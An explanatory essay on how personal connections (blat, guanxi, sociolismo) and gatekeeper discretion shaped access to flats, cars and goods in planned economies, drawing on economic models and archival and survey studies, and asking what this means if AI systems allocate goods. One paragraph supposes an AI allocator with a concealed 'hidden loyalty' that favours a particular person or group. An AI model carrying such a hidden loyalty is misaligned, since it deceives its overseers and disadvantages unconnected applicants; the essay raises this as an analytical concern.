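# Connections and privilege in planned economies, and what they suggest about power when AI allocates goods

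## What are access networks and AI allocation?

An access network is a set of personal ties through which people obtain goods that others control. Such networks exist in every society, but they were unusually important in the Soviet Union and the other planned economies of twentieth-century Eastern Europe, where a family could have the money for a car or a flat and still be unable to get one. AI allocation means having an AI system decide, wholly or in part, who receives a good. Access networks are relevant to AI allocation because an AI system that distributed goods directly would do work that Soviet planners, housing commissions and shops once did, and knowing people in those places mattered a good deal to Soviet citizens.

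Late in 1980, a Moscow couple learned that their long-pending application to buy a Soviet-made subcompact car had reached the top of the list. The car cost 8,700 rubles, about four and a half years of the average wage, and they did not have the money. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Where telephone books and tinfoil are luxuries*, the wife started telephoning all her friends for loans in the morning and had the whole sum by the end of the day. If she had raised the money while the application was still pending, the couple still could not have bought a car without paying a large premium to somebody who already had one.

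Flats were even harder to get. Soviet builders had completed an average of 2.2 million housing units a year since the mid-1950s, yet Morton (1979) estimated that 30 percent or more of urban households still lived communally or in factory dormitories. No flats stood vacant, and most newlyweds lived with their parents for years. Rent was low. One tenant in the Monitor's report paid about 24 rubles a month for three rooms with heating and a telephone, roughly a seventh of an average wage. Almost anyone could afford that, so far more people wanted flats than could get them. Economists call it a shortage when people want more of a good at its official price than is available.

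### From the plan to the shop counter

In a planned or "command" economy, officials coordinate production through directives, targets and rations, a task that a market economy leaves to buyers and sellers. The Politburo, the small committee that ran the Communist Party, was at the top of the Soviet system. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005), a survey of evidence from the Stalin-era archives, shows that Politburo members set the investment budget and grain collections, but also decided retail prices, which goods shops carried and even the opening of new stores.

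Below them Gosplan, the state planning commission, drew up material balances. Each balance covered a single good in physical units, such as tonnes of steel, and compared the supply planners expected with the amount they had promised to users. In the early 1930s Gosplan's fullest set covered only thirty raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery. The developed system needed tens of thousands of balances for each plan period, according to the encyclopedia entry *Command Economy*. Industrial ministries turned the totals into orders telling their enterprises what to make and what supplies to expect. The enterprises delivered to one another and to the shops, which sold to the public at prices the state had fixed, sometimes for a decade or more.

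Everyone along this chain handled goods they did not own. A gatekeeper is anyone who can give or withhold such goods, from a minister with a quota of trucks to a shop assistant with a crate of lemons. On paper, the plan left gatekeepers little discretion, meaning freedom to decide a case without a binding rule, but the archives show they had more in practice. Nearly all the plans in the ministries' files are labeled "draft" or "preliminary", and researchers have found only one finalized annual plan, for light industry in 1939. Almost any superior could later change a plan. In early 1933, for example, the Politburo rejected a vehicle distribution plan that its own transport committee had approved. It tripled the Kazakh party committee's share and gave 90 percent of the vehicles to the bodies that controlled farm producers.

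Such a decision, in which a person sets aside what the allocation rule or system has produced, is an override. Because overrides were always possible, petitions were always worth trying, and superiors received enormous numbers of them. One Politburo meeting in March 1932 had 171 points on its agenda. Most of what petitioners and superiors said to each other in private is lost, so Gregory and Harrison can only guess that a politician like Stalin weighed the benefit of satisfying an influential regional or industrial leader. Their evidence stops in 1953, though *Command Economy* describes the system as changing little from the 1930s until the reforms of the late 1980s.

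According to Colgate University's *Housing in the USSR*, access to housing and consumer goods depended on a person's position in society and place of work. Many employers had flats to give out, and local industries controlled most of the housing in the newer towns, which numbered more than a thousand by 1985. Employers had a say even where the city kept the waiting list. Personnel departments and workplace committees wrote recommendations, and a bad reference could move an applicant down, according to Colgate University's *The waiting list for housing*. A worker who quarrelled with the factory's management therefore risked their chance of a flat as well as their wage. Trade unions ran the waiting lists for cars after the war.

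### Money in a "nonmonetary" system

People in the Soviet Union still earned and spent rubles. Nonmonetary allocation here means distribution in which rank, rules, queues or favours determine who gets a good more than ability to pay does, even if money changes hands.

The label is easiest to defend inside state industry. *Command Economy* describes Soviet money there as "passive", meaning that it measured and monitored what the plan had already ordered. A factory with rubles in the bank had no right to steel that the planners had assigned elsewhere. The leadership had good reason to keep money passive, since managers who could spend freely could also have pulled resources away from the plan. This is what the system's logic required, but managers did not fully comply. Gregory and Harrison report that producers in the Stalin era pushed steadily for higher prices and continued to value money,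 even traceable money in bank accounts.

How much money helped a Soviet household depended on what it wanted to buy. Access to food depended partly on money, because farmers' markets sold better produce than the state shops, sometimes at five times the price or more. Money counted for much less in housing. Henry Morton contrasts the Soviet Union, which rationed urban housing mainly by allocation, with the United States, which rations it mainly by price, though even Soviet cities had a housing market for people who could pay to get around the official process. Cars fell somewhere in between. After the Second World War, a Pobeda sedan cost 16,000 rubles and the smaller Moskvich 9,000, when an average worker earned about 600 a month. Those prices shut out most of the population, but Siegelbaum recounts in *Cars for Comrades* that demand still exceeded output by so much that buyers could wait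 upwards of six years. People needed money to join the queue for a car, but it did not shorten their wait.

### Four ways to allocate a good

Suppose there are a hundred cars and a thousand people who want one. The cars could be allocated in four broad ways: by price, by queue or lottery, by a rule of need or merit, or at an official's discretion. Queues and lotteries form one category because neither ranks applicants by what they can pay or what they deserve. Personal ties can influence each method at a different point.

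One option is for the seller to raise the price until only a hundred buyers remain. Connections matter little during the sale, because a seller who gives a friend a discount on the car loses money. They matter earlier, in finding well-paid work or, as with the Moscow couple, in getting a loan. The usual objection to this method is that it favours people with money.

If the price stays low, the cars can go to whoever comes first. Queuing takes time, and sometimes endurance. Cowen and Tabarrok reprint an eyewitness account of Soviet citizens who stood through a freezing December night to register for a car, then waited eighteen months for delivery and were considered lucky. A queue is less impartial than it looks, because people who keep the list, know when a delivery is due, or can set an item aside before the doors open can favour their acquaintances. Russians called getting scarce things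 through acquaintances and returned favours *blat*. A lottery is harder to manipulate, because well-connected people can gain an advantage only by influencing who may enter or by rigging the draw. According to a note in *Appealing for a Car* (2016), by the historian Luminita Gatejel, winning a national lottery was the only legal way for an ordinary Soviet citizen to obtain a car before the war.

Lotteries also show what a place at the front was worth. Time's *Soviet Union* reported that buyers would pay lottery winners twice the list price for a new car. The gap between what a rationed good is worth to those who want it and what they officially pay is its scarcity rent:

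scarcity rent = value to the person who wants it − official price

When a car was worth twice its list price, the rent (the gap between the two) equaled the list price. If the same ratio held for the couple's subcompact in 1980, which is only a guess, their turn on the list was worth 8,700 rubles. Whoever controls the list can give that value to a friend without taking any money.

A rule of need or merit gives the good to people who meet stated conditions. In the 1960s a Soviet family could join the housing list if each member had less than 4.5 square metres of living space, if the building was dangerous or if somebody with active tuberculosis lived there. Merit rules let war invalids and Heroes of the Soviet Union go ahead of their turn, and let writers, composers and scholars with doctorates claim up to 20 square metres above the norm. Such rules constrain officials, provided that somebody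 checks. But people with influence can shape the categories, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Soviet Life* (1985) calls one of the favoured groups, "responsible workers", deliberately vague. They can also shape the evidence, such as room measurements and written references.

Under discretion, an official chooses who gets a good, so a connection can help without anyone having to get around the rules. Access depends on administrative proximity, meaning closeness to the people who decide, whether by office, place or acquaintance. The people with the most of it belonged to the *nomenklatura*, the list of posts that the Party filled or approved and, by extension, the people who held them. Ordinary citizens had to write letters. Gatejel found that people in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Romania petitioned the authorities for cars as a favour, and that over time many came to ask for them as something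 they were owed.

Real systems mix these methods. The Soviet Union allocated cars through prices, waiting lists, proof of legal income, reserved shares for favoured groups, and exceptions made by officials. The most flexible part of such a mixture tends to undo the rest. In housing, someone with enough power could override the rules without changing them. *Pravda*, the Party's newspaper, complained that "a sudden telephone call" often decided who got an apartment, after which the families of football players moved in and the whole queue moved back.

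Changing how goods are allocated does not end the shortage either. Under Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union after Stalin, the government set up rental garages so that any citizen could hire a car for a moderate sum. The scheme was sincerely egalitarian, but Gatejel (2009) explains in *Privat oder Staatlich?* that output stayed far below demand, the rental cars were few and in terrible repair, and the state kept supplying selected groups because it could not supply everybody.

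### Three degrees of AI allocation

An AI allocator is an AI system that decides who receives a good, whether formally or in practice. Some allocators determine more of the outcome than others.

At the lowest degree, the AI advises an official. For example, a housing commission might receive a ranked list of applicants, with reasons, and then vote. The commission's members remain the gatekeepers, and a telephone call to one of them can work as it did for the football players' families. But if they always approve the ranking without reading it, the AI has become the allocator, even if its legal role is only advisory.

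At a higher degree, the AI decides within limits that people set. A city council might set the space norms and priority groups and let the system assign each flat. Because no clerk handles individual cases, people gain less from knowing one, but they may gain more from knowing those who write the limits, supply the data or can override the system.

At the highest degree, the AI plans both production and distribution. It takes over the work of Gosplan, the ministries and the shops, deciding how many flats to build and who moves into them. It can therefore influence the size of the shortage, which a housing commission cannot. Because one system controls every stage, whoever can instruct it has power over more of the economy than any single ministry had.

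An AI system involved in allocation to any degree might have a hidden loyalty, a concealed disposition to favour a particular person or group. Soviet favouritism needed people to make calls and do favours, and some of them talked about it. An AI with a hidden loyalty would favour that person or group without anyone having to call and ask.

Once payment stops deciding who gets what, closeness to the allocator may take its place. Whether it does depends largely on why connections mattered so much in the Soviet Union. If the main cause was shortage, people would have little need for connections under an AI planner that produced enough of everything. The exception would be positional goods, such as a particular house or a place at the top of a list, which more production can't supply to everyone. The right to live in Moscow was one such good, and men from the provinces paid Muscovite women to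 marry them to get it. If the main cause was that some people could override the rules for others, abundance would help less, because that power could pass intact to whoever controls the AI.

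## Why do people trade favours when prices do not ration goods?

A rationed good carries a scarcity rent, which is the gap between its worth and its official price. Shop assistants, officials and people in queues can all capture some of this rent, so it does not always go to the person who ends up with the good. Trading favours is one way to capture it. The rent depends on how scarce the good is and how low the state has set its price.

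### The size of the rent

To add up the rent on a whole year's output of cars, economists rank would-be buyers by the most each would pay. They then look at the marginal buyer, the last person to get a car if the cars went out in that order:

total scarcity rent = (value to the marginal buyer − official price) × quantity

Suppose a factory makes 100 cars a year and the official price is 5,000 rubles. If buyers are ranked by how much they would pay, the hundredth would pay 10,000 rubles, and each buyer after that would pay 50 rubles less. At the official price 200 people want a car, so half go without. In a free market every car would sell for 10,000 rubles, so the total rent is (10,000 − 5,000) × 100, or 500,000 rubles. Buyers near the top would pay more than 10,000, but the rent excludes that extra because they would keep it in a free market too.

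In a free market the half million would go to the seller. With the price at 5,000, other people can get it.

### Who gets the rent

Some buyers compete for goods by waiting in line. Barzel (1974), in *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting*, was among the first economists to analyse this. Say a kilo of meat costs 2 rubles, and the marginal buyer values the meat at 5 rubles and an hour of free time at 1 ruble. The line will lengthen until the wait reaches three hours, which uses up that buyer's whole gain of 3 rubles. A pensioner who values the meat equally but an hour at half a ruble gives up 1.50 rubles' worth of time and still gains 1.50 rubles. An engineer who values an hour at 2 rubles stays away unless the meat is worth at least 8 rubles to them.

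Waiting time can therefore bring demand into line with supply much as a flexible price would, as it does in the model estimated by Alderman (1987) in *Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms*. But a seller can spend the money a buyer pays, while nobody gains the three hours a buyer spends in line. Competing on speed can waste effort in a similar way. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* applies Barzel's reasoning to more than 73,000 homestead claims and finds that settlers raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier, which reduced their gains from winning. A friend behind the counter was worth about as much to a Soviet shopper as the time in line that the friend could save them.

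The people who control supply can also take the rent. Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *Pervasive Shortages under Socialism*, argued that ministry officials and factory managers did this, and that they created shortages for the purpose. The state treasury took nearly all the profit a Soviet industry earned at official prices, so the officials and managers gained almost nothing from it. They could keep a bribe. For them the official price therefore worked like a tax on each unit sold, and they did best by choosing the output at which total bribes were largest. If D(Q) is what the marginal buyer would pay when output is Q, and P is the official price, they maximise

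D(Q) × Q − P × Q

which is the total scarcity rent again.

In the car example, making 200 cars would meet all demand at the official price and leave no rent. Making 150 would yield 375,000 rubles in bribes, 100 would yield 500,000, and 50 would yield 375,000 again. A bribe-taking industry therefore makes only 100. If the government raises the official price to 7,000 rubles to shrink the shortage, the most profitable output falls to 80 cars, because each sale now brings in a smaller bribe. In the published version of the paper, Shleifer and Vishny (1992) also concluded that freeing prices would succeed only if firms could keep their profits.

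The argument holds only if the industry acts as a single seller. If factories competed for bribes, they would undercut one another until the bribes disappeared, and Shleifer and Vishny assume that the ministry prevents this. They also assume that customers just pay the bribe, though they grant that real customers queued and lobbied as well. How the rent is divided between bribes and queues matters for everyone else, because a bribe moves money from one person to another while queuing takes hours away from work. The problem also occurs outside socialism. The paper gives the example of public telephone companies in Brazil and France, where people waited a long time for a line and a bribe could shorten the wait.

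A gatekeeper can take the rent in kind instead of in cash. A shop assistant might put aside a winter coat for a dentist, who later finds the assistant an appointment that other patients wait months for. The state owns the coat and receives the same official price whoever buys it, so the assistant loses very little by doing the favour. Each gives away something that belongs to the state and gets something that money alone would not easily buy.

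No court would have made the dentist return the favour. Soviet managers could not enforce their unofficial deals in court either, and Gregory and Harrison report that these deals rested on a handshake and personal friendship. *Reciprocal Exchange* (Kranton 1996) models such arrangements. Two people who know each other well keep doing favours because whoever cheats loses the relationship. When shops are well stocked, that loss hardly matters and the arrangement falls apart, but when it is hard to buy anything from strangers, the loss is serious enough that people keep their word.

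Favours also make it harder to buy from strangers. When more people deal with acquaintances, fewer trade openly, and those who do have to search longer. Kranton gives the example of Cairo, where people use connections to find goods, jobs and housing because these are hard to get anonymously, which is in turn because so many people use connections. Two otherwise identical economies can settle into different habits depending on how many people traded favours at the start, and favours can survive even where a market would serve everyone better. Markets can also displace favours, as when the !Kung of southern Africa gave up reciprocal exchange after they came into contact with Botswana's market economy.

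Kranton's model suggests that people might keep trading favours for some time after shortages in Soviet shops had ended. It cannot explain the shortages themselves, because it has no planners or official prices.

### Why the shortages lasted

Some Soviet shortages lasted for decades, although the government could have raised prices at any time. The economist Oskar Lange had long before offered the explanation that planners needed time to find the right prices. Shleifer and Vishny found this implausible because planners had left cars underpriced and scarce for decades. They accepted that concern for the poor might explain cheap food and housing, but it could hardly explain cheap cars, since a government that wanted to absorb the savings of the rich would have charged more for luxuries.

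The Hungarian economist János Kornai looked for the cause in the finances of state firms. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) called a firm's budget constraint soft when another institution, typically the state, will cover the firm's overspending. The help may be a subsidy, a tax exemption or an easy loan. Kornai (2014) later added that the constraint becomes soft when firms come to expect rescue, which takes more than a single bailout. A factory that expects rescue has little reason to economise on steel, even if the price rises. When every factory orders as much steel as it can get, there is never enough. Kornai therefore thought that flexible prices could not cure the shortage.

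Unlike firms, households that overspent went without, so Shleifer and Vishny were puzzled that consumer goods were short too. The explanation was siphoning, in which firms bought up goods meant for the shops and used them in production, leaving families with money they could not spend. *Plan, Siphoning, and Corruption in the Soviet Command Economy* (Harrison and Kim, 2001) cites evidence from post-war archives that firms did this on a substantial scale.

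Bajt (1991), in *Irrelevance of the Soft Budget Constraint for the Shortage Phenomenon*, objected that Kornai's account treats the firms that buy inputs and the firms that sell them as if they faced different price rules, when every firm does both. Bajt attributed most of the excess demand to the state's wish for fast growth. The two accounts overlap, because the archives show that soft budgets also came from the state's priorities. According to Gregory and Harrison, the Soviet leadership gave up financial discipline to push through industrialisation and military build-up, and quickly abandoned its attempts to restore it.

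The archival evidence gives much less support to Shleifer and Vishny. If producers relied on bribes for their income, they should have lobbied for low official prices. Harrison and Kim could not find any that did. Producers pushed for higher prices, mainly because the state set their targets in rubles. A factory that could charge more per machine could meet its target with fewer machines. Managers did take side payments, but often spent them on supplies they needed to fulfil the plan.

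This is strong evidence against the idea that producers created shortages to collect bribes. It is much weaker evidence on whether people exploited shortages that already existed. Harrison and Kim agree that many did, and that bribery was among the most common methods. Favouritism needs only a shortage and someone with discretion over who gets the goods, whether or not that person caused the shortage.

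### When rationing serves need better than price

The Soviet state could have removed the rent by charging more, but the goods would then have gone to people with money, who are not always the people who need them most. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, worked out when pricing or rationing better matches goods to need.

The paper compares two simple schemes for sharing out a fixed supply. One gives everyone the same ration. The other sells the good at the price that clears the market. Weitzman measures both against an ideal in which people receive what they would buy if all incomes were equal, and squares each person's shortfall or excess so that large errors count for more. The average error under equal rations is the variance of people's needs. Under prices it is the variance in purchases that comes from differences in income.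 So

advantage of prices = variance due to need − variance due to income

Suppose half of households need six sacks of heating fuel and half need four. An equal ration of five gives every household one sack too many or too few, so the average squared error is 1. If the fuel is sold instead, and richer households buy two sacks more than they need while poorer ones buy two fewer, the average squared error is 4, and rationing does better. If income shifts purchases by only half a sack either way, the error is 0.25, and prices do better. Rationing therefore suits a good that everyone needs in similar amounts in a society with large differences in income, and prices suit the opposite case.

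Weitzman acknowledged that this leaves out who receives the money when the state sells the good, which he said "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". If the government returned the money to the poor, the conclusion could change.

The model also assumes that everyone receives the equal ration and that no gatekeeper keeps back fuel for friends. A higher market-clearing price strengthens the case for rationing because it makes income count for more. But if the official price stays the same, it also raises the scarcity rent, so people have the most to gain from getting round rationing when the case for it is strongest.

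### A hundred flats and a thousand applicants

A city with a hundred flats for a thousand families can't divide them equally, so the closest it can come to an equal ration is to give each family an equal chance of getting one. A small amount of discretion over who gets a flat can make those chances very unequal.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 flats, and 50 of them have connections in the housing office. In a fair lottery, everyone has a 10 percent chance. If officials instead give 20 of the flats to connected applicants and then hold a lottery for the other 80, the 980 people still without a flat each have a chance of 80/980, or about 8 percent. A connected applicant has a 40 percent chance of getting one of the first 20 flats and, failing that, the same 8 percent chance in the lottery, which makes about 45 percent overall.

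The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of discretion, and for a city with 900 flats.

| Flats | Flats given at discretion | Chance for a connected applicant | Chance for anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 20 | 45% | 8% |
| 100 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| 900 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 900 | 20 | 94% | 90% |
| 900 | 50 | 100% | 89% |

Suppose 1,000 people apply for flats and 50 of them have connections in the housing office. If there are 100 flats and officials can allocate a fifth of them at their discretion, a connected applicant is more than five times as likely to get one as anybody else. If there are 900 flats and officials have enough discretion to house all 50 connected applicants, those applicants are only about an eighth more likely to get one than everyone else. The procedure is still unfair, since all 100 people who go without are unconnected, but far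 fewer people have a reason to look for a contact in the housing office.

Favouritism of this kind would also be hard for its victims to notice. In the city with 100 flats, it lowers each unconnected applicant's chance of getting one by less than two percentage points. Most of them would have failed in a fair lottery too, and none can tell from their own result that anything was wrong.

The example covers one good allocated once, and repeated favours widen the gap. If the same 50 people have the same advantage in separate allocations of flats, cars and holiday places, each of them has about an 83 percent chance of getting at least one of the three, compared with about 23 percent for anyone else. A connected person who gets a flat may then be able to do more for others. Çelebi (2024), in *Substitutability in Favor Exchange*, modelled networks in which some people lose less than others by doing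 a favour. In one illustration, a favour is worth 9 to the person who receives it. People who lose 1.3 by doing a favour can keep up two relationships each. Those who lose 1 can keep up four, and when they can also pay for favours, they form all four with people as well placed as themselves.

The example also keeps the 50 as a fixed group and leaves out how they became connected. Some would have inherited their contacts from their parents. An outsider with little to offer in return would find it hard to join them, and the same families might do well in one allocation after another.

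The number of flats is fixed in the example, but the officials who hand out the 20 discretionary flats may have some say in how many the city builds. Increasing the number from 100 to 900 would cut the advantage they can offer a friend from about 37 percentage points to 4. An official who profits from favours therefore has a reason to keep flats scarce. The profit need not be a bribe. Gregory and Harrison report that Stalin's circle used its reserve of scarce vehicles for political gain in 1932 and 1933.

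## How did ordinary people get scarce goods through connections?

Stalin's circle had a reserve of vehicles to hand out, but ordinary people relied on blat, which meant favours from people they knew, such as a cousin in a shoe shop or a neighbour who nursed at a good hospital.

### From a surgeon to a flat

Barsukova (2013), in *Блатной Советский Союз, или Экономика взаимных услуг*, describes a man who moved up the queue for a flat at record speed. A trade union committee ran the queue, and the man's wife had helped the committee chairman's son get in to see a good surgeon.

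An exchange like this began when someone needed something that the official channel would provide slowly or not at all. The couple faced a long wait for a flat, and the chairman had a sick son. An acquaintance then made the connection. The wife did not have to know the surgeon well, because a friend of a friend was enough. The surgeon and the chairman were both gatekeepers, since each controlled access to something scarce. The hour the surgeon spent with the boy would otherwise have gone to another patient.

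The chairman now owed the couple a favor, though neither side would have put it that way. They would have said that the wife had helped a worried parent, and that the chairman was helping friends when the couple's name later moved up the list. The other families on the list had to wait longer.

Nobody wrote such debts down, but people remembered them. Barsukova describes two rules: never forget a favour, and never forget a refusal from someone who could have helped. The return might come years later, but it had to be on a roughly similar scale. Asking too often was bad manners. People did bring cognac or French perfume to say thank you, but no one thought a bottle of cognac settled the debt for help in getting a flat.

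### Purchases, bribes and favours

A state shop sold meat with plenty of bone and fat to whoever stood in line. A customer with a friend behind the counter could collect a good cut at the back door for the official price. The friend's favor was access, since the customer still paid for the meat. This made blat, the use of such connections, hard to tell from ordinary shopping, although it left the worse cuts for other customers. People also used blat to get things that nobody could buy openly, such as a place in a sought-after school or an exemption from military service.

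A bribe pays for a decision, and the two sides need never meet again. Barsukova treats bribery as the alternative for people who had no suitable contact, and says it carried less prestige. People could also combine bribery with blat, because a well-placed friend could tell them whom to bribe and how much to offer. Soviet law punished bribery but not blat as such.

In *Economies of favors or corrupt societies* (2014), a lecture published by Baltic Worlds, the sociologist Alena Ledeneva suggests distinguishing blat from friendship by whose resources are used. She calls help from one's own pocket friendship and help at public expense a "favor of access". By this test, a surgeon who lends a friend money is acting out of friendship, but letting that friend skip the hospital queue is blat.

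The people involved seldom saw it so clearly, partly because they were often asking for something they had a right to. A war veteran could be fully entitled to a flat, but so could large families, single mothers and many other veterans, and there were not enough flats for all of them. A contact in the housing office could move the veteran's file to the top of the pile. The official would break no rule about who qualified, and an auditor who checked the veteran's papers would find nothing wrong.

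### What people told Ledeneva

Ledeneva carried out 56 in-depth interviews in Russia between August 1994 and April 1995. She explains in *Practices of Exchange and Networking in Russia* (1999) that the timing mattered because people no longer felt inhibited about discussing blat but still remembered Soviet life well. She also used the interviews in *Russia's Economy of Favours* (1998), the first full-scale study of blat.

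Žiliukaitė's *Blato ryšių Lietuvoje vėlyvuoju sovietmečiu analizė* sets out four kinds of needs that people met through blat. Some were regular, such as food and clothing. Others were occasional, such as a holiday voucher or a trip abroad. A third kind came with stages of life, such as a nursery place, a first job, a wedding or a funeral. The fourth kind was other people's needs. Someone who could get medicine would also get it for a colleague's mother, so a favour could benefit someone several steps removed from the person who controlled the goods.

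Shop and warehouse staff were central to these exchanges, since nearly all goods passed through their hands. Warehouse managers sat in the front rows at theatre premieres because actors and writers valued their friendship. By the 1970s and 1980s, colleges that trained people for retail had more applicants per place than technical institutes did. Masseurs and bathhouse attendants were useful too, because they could ask their important clients for favours, though those clients did not regard them as equals. Russians called such contacts "needed people", and the short form of the phrase also meant a latrine.

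Some people became brokers, who put others in touch and benefited from the exchanges. Ledeneva's main example is a doctor, Natalia, who both exploited the system and was exploited by it. Others kept notebooks listing their contacts and what each could supply, such as furniture or medicines. A satirical magazine mocked these notebooks as early as 1933. Within families, women usually maintained the contacts.

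When Ledeneva raised the subject of blat, people smiled and asked, "Why ask me?" They said that everybody else used it, while they themselves only helped their friends. She therefore asked how things were done in general, or how the family had managed to get a telephone, and let the personal stories come out along the way. Her interviews are good evidence of how favours were arranged, but they can't show how many people arranged them. Her 56 interviewees were also talkative people looking back on their youth, and they may have remembered the friendships better than the people who lost out because of them. There is still little doubt about the general picture, because émigrés had described blat to Harvard researchers in the 1950s.

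### How common it was

The best numerical evidence in these studies comes from Lithuania, which was part of the Soviet Union until 1990. Žiliukaitė analysed a survey from the summer of 2014 that asked 1,009 people aged 45 and over about their lives some 25 years earlier. When asked directly how often they had used blat, 14 percent said often, 41 percent sometimes and 43 percent never.

The survey also asked how people had got five kinds of scarce goods and services, from good food to holiday vouchers. In response, 66 percent of the sample named a relative, friend, neighbour, colleague or acquaintance outside their own household. Many of them evidently did not consider this blat. Among people who had got things through both close and distant contacts, 30 percent said they had never used blat.

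Much of the gap comes from how people understood the word blat. When someone helped an acquaintance get something and expected the same in return, 61 percent of respondents called it blat, but only 42 percent did when the helper expected nothing. The higher figure, 66 percent, is therefore the better guide to how many people relied on contacts. Both figures depend on old memories. The youngest respondents had been about twenty at the time, and many people who were senior enough in the 1980s to have the best connections had died by 2014. Žiliukaitė's team had hoped to map whole networks, but 15 trial interviews convinced them that people could no longer recall the details.

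### The factory's fixer

Factories had much the same trouble as families. A plan might assign a factory a hundred carloads of steel, but the supplier still had to deliver it, and had dozens of other desperate customers. So the factory sent a *tolkach*, or "pusher", to sit in the supplier's office, make friends and get the steel shipped.

Belova's *Economic Crime and Punishment* uses the files of the Communist Party's control commission from the 1930s to explain why even an honest manager needed a tolkach, a fixer who obtained supplies through connections. When supplies fail, the manager complains to the ministry, which replies that the factory should make do with less. Buying more steel on the side is illegal, and so is employing a tolkach. The factory's approved staff list has no such post, so the manager has to hide the salary in the budget. The supplier then wants a higher price or some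 of the factory's own products in exchange. To pay, the manager overcharges the factory's customers or sells to customers outside the plan. The manager has now broken the law more than five times without taking any money for personal use.

In one surviving set of terms, the chairman of a supply agency in Rostov proposed paying each tolkach a fixed 400 rubles, plus 6 rubles for every planned carload of metal after the first 80 percent and 12 rubles for every extra load of low-quality metal. The agency was thus ready to pay a bonus for metal it was already due under the plan.

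The economist Joseph Berliner found the same thing decades before the archives opened. For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), he interviewed former Soviet managers who had emigrated, and learned that they had relied heavily on tolkachi and personal connections to get supplies. Without them, many factories would have missed their targets. Émigrés may exaggerate the faults of the country they left, and the commission's files cover only people who were investigated, but the two sources agree closely.

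The commission's inspectors were unsure how harshly to treat such managers. A glassworks traded window glass for fish and dairy products to feed its canteen, and its director was taken to court and expelled from the Party. A tyre factory in Yaroslavl traded tyres for confectionery, among other deals, but its managers faced little punishment because the factory had met its plan.

*Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) calls this kind of rule-breaking loyal because managers did it to fulfil the plan, but it still harmed households. Factories used the same unplanned cash that paid the tolkach to buy goods meant for families, a practice called siphoning. By the paper's estimate, siphoning averaged 21.3 percent of retail sales of consumer goods between 1969 and 1990. The estimate is the difference between what shops sold and what families reported spending, so errors in the family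 surveys would affect it. If it is roughly right, the favours that kept factories running were one reason families needed connections to get consumer goods.

### Did favours open doors or close them?

Ledeneva argues that blat reduced the gap between people inside the official system of privileges and people outside it. A Soviet citizen without money or rank could still live better by knowing people. In Barsukova's example, tinned sprats set aside for an academician ended up on an ordinary person's table because that person's mother-in-law had access to the closed shop.

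Ledeneva also accepts the criticisms of blat. When goods were scarce, giving them to one person meant refusing someone else. Gatekeepers who kept goods back for their friends made the shortage worse for everyone else, and people who could not take part in blat complained that it was unfair.

The Lithuanian survey allows a rough test. Žiliukaitė scored each person's standard of living from 0 to 15, based on their access to the five kinds of scarce goods, their housing quality and whether their family had travelled abroad.

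| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Senior officials and managers | 8.6 |
| Workers in shops, catering and supply | 7.5 |
| Highly qualified specialists | 6.4 |
| Farm workers | 4.7 |
| Got goods through close and distant contacts | 8.0 |
| Got goods only through relatives and friends outside the household | 6.8 |
| Got goods only through their own job or household | 5.9 |

Shop workers lived better than engineers and doctors, so official rank did not decide everything. They also shared some of what they got. Among people who could often get good food, 61 percent had helped acquaintances get it too, compared with 34 percent of those who could get it only now and then. People without rank could therefore get scarce goods through blat.

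People mostly helped their friends and relatives get scarce goods. Of those who helped others, 53 percent helped only people close to them, and 5 percent helped only more distant acquaintances. A farm worker whose relatives were all farm workers had little to gain from this kind of help. About a third of the sample had got nothing through contacts outside their household. By the survey's figures, roughly one person in seven had got none of the five kinds of goods by any route.

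The scores for contacts probably overstate how much contacts helped. The survey asked about sources separately for each kind of good, so people who got more kinds of goods had more chances to name different sources. Well-connected people also tended to have better jobs. But neither problem affects the top and bottom of the table of occupations, where senior officials were still ahead and farm workers far behind. Blat reduced the effect of the official hierarchy for people in the middle who had something to trade, but it did not overturn the hierarchy, and it put people who knew nobody useful at a further disadvantage.

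Getting goods through connections may also have helped the hierarchy last. Barsukova points out that people put their energy into getting around the closed shops rather than protesting against them. Someone who got a good winter coat through a friend had less reason to be angry about how coats were distributed.

### Guanxi and sociolismo

Similar practices developed in other planned economies. Before China's market reforms, people used *guanxi* (relations or connections) to get rationed goods, better jobs and permits. In *Gifts, Favors and Banquets* (1994), the anthropologist Mayfair Yang describes how people cultivate these connections by giving presents, hosting meals and doing favours so that others feel obliged to help them later.

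This is close to blat, but the Chinese were more open about creating the debt. A Russian who had received a favour preferred to call it friendship, and the gift that followed was a token. In Yang's account, the gift or dinner often comes first, and both sides understand that it creates an obligation. People in China had a developed etiquette about how much to give and when, and Ledeneva thinks this sense of proportion limited the practice more effectively than in Russia.

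Cubans call their version *sociolismo*, a pun on *socialismo* and *socio*, a word for a business partner or buddy. Close friends and relatives help each other without expecting anything back, while more distant acquaintances might want shampoo or a piece of chicken in return. Whole workplaces can also trade favors. In Pinar del Río province, one state company gave a local hospital paper, pens and other scarce supplies, and the company's employees got special treatment there in exchange.

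These three countries had different traditions of friendship and gift-giving, but all developed trade in favours under rationing. Culture seems to have affected how people traded favours more than whether they did. Barsukova would put more weight on culture, at least for Russia, and argues that blat required shortage, a state that gave some groups better access than others, and a habit of trusting a doctor one knew over a doctor with a certificate.

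### After the market reforms

When prices rose and the shops filled up in the 1990s, Russians no longer needed connections to buy sausages, and the word blat almost disappeared from everyday speech. Favours also lost most of their importance for daily shopping in Lithuania. In Kranton's model, the habit of trading favours could outlast the shortage, but people mostly stopped using favours to get ordinary consumer goods.

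Connections remained valuable wherever somebody still controlled access. Barsukova's examples are cheap loans, well-paid jobs, quick licences, state contracts and early news of changes in the law. Businesses needed such contacts in the first years after the reforms, when they could not rely on courts to protect property or enforce contracts. As the laws improved, the contacts increasingly hindered fair competition. Post-Soviet officials were also more likely to charge a standard price for favours, whereas a Soviet official might have wanted help with a child's schooling in return.

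Ledeneva argues that blat gave people without power, such as shoppers with a friend at the butcher's, some way round the rules. In her account, that kind of connection disappeared, and the networks around the Russian state under Vladimir Putin reward insiders, such as businessmen with friends in the ministry, and shut out competitors.

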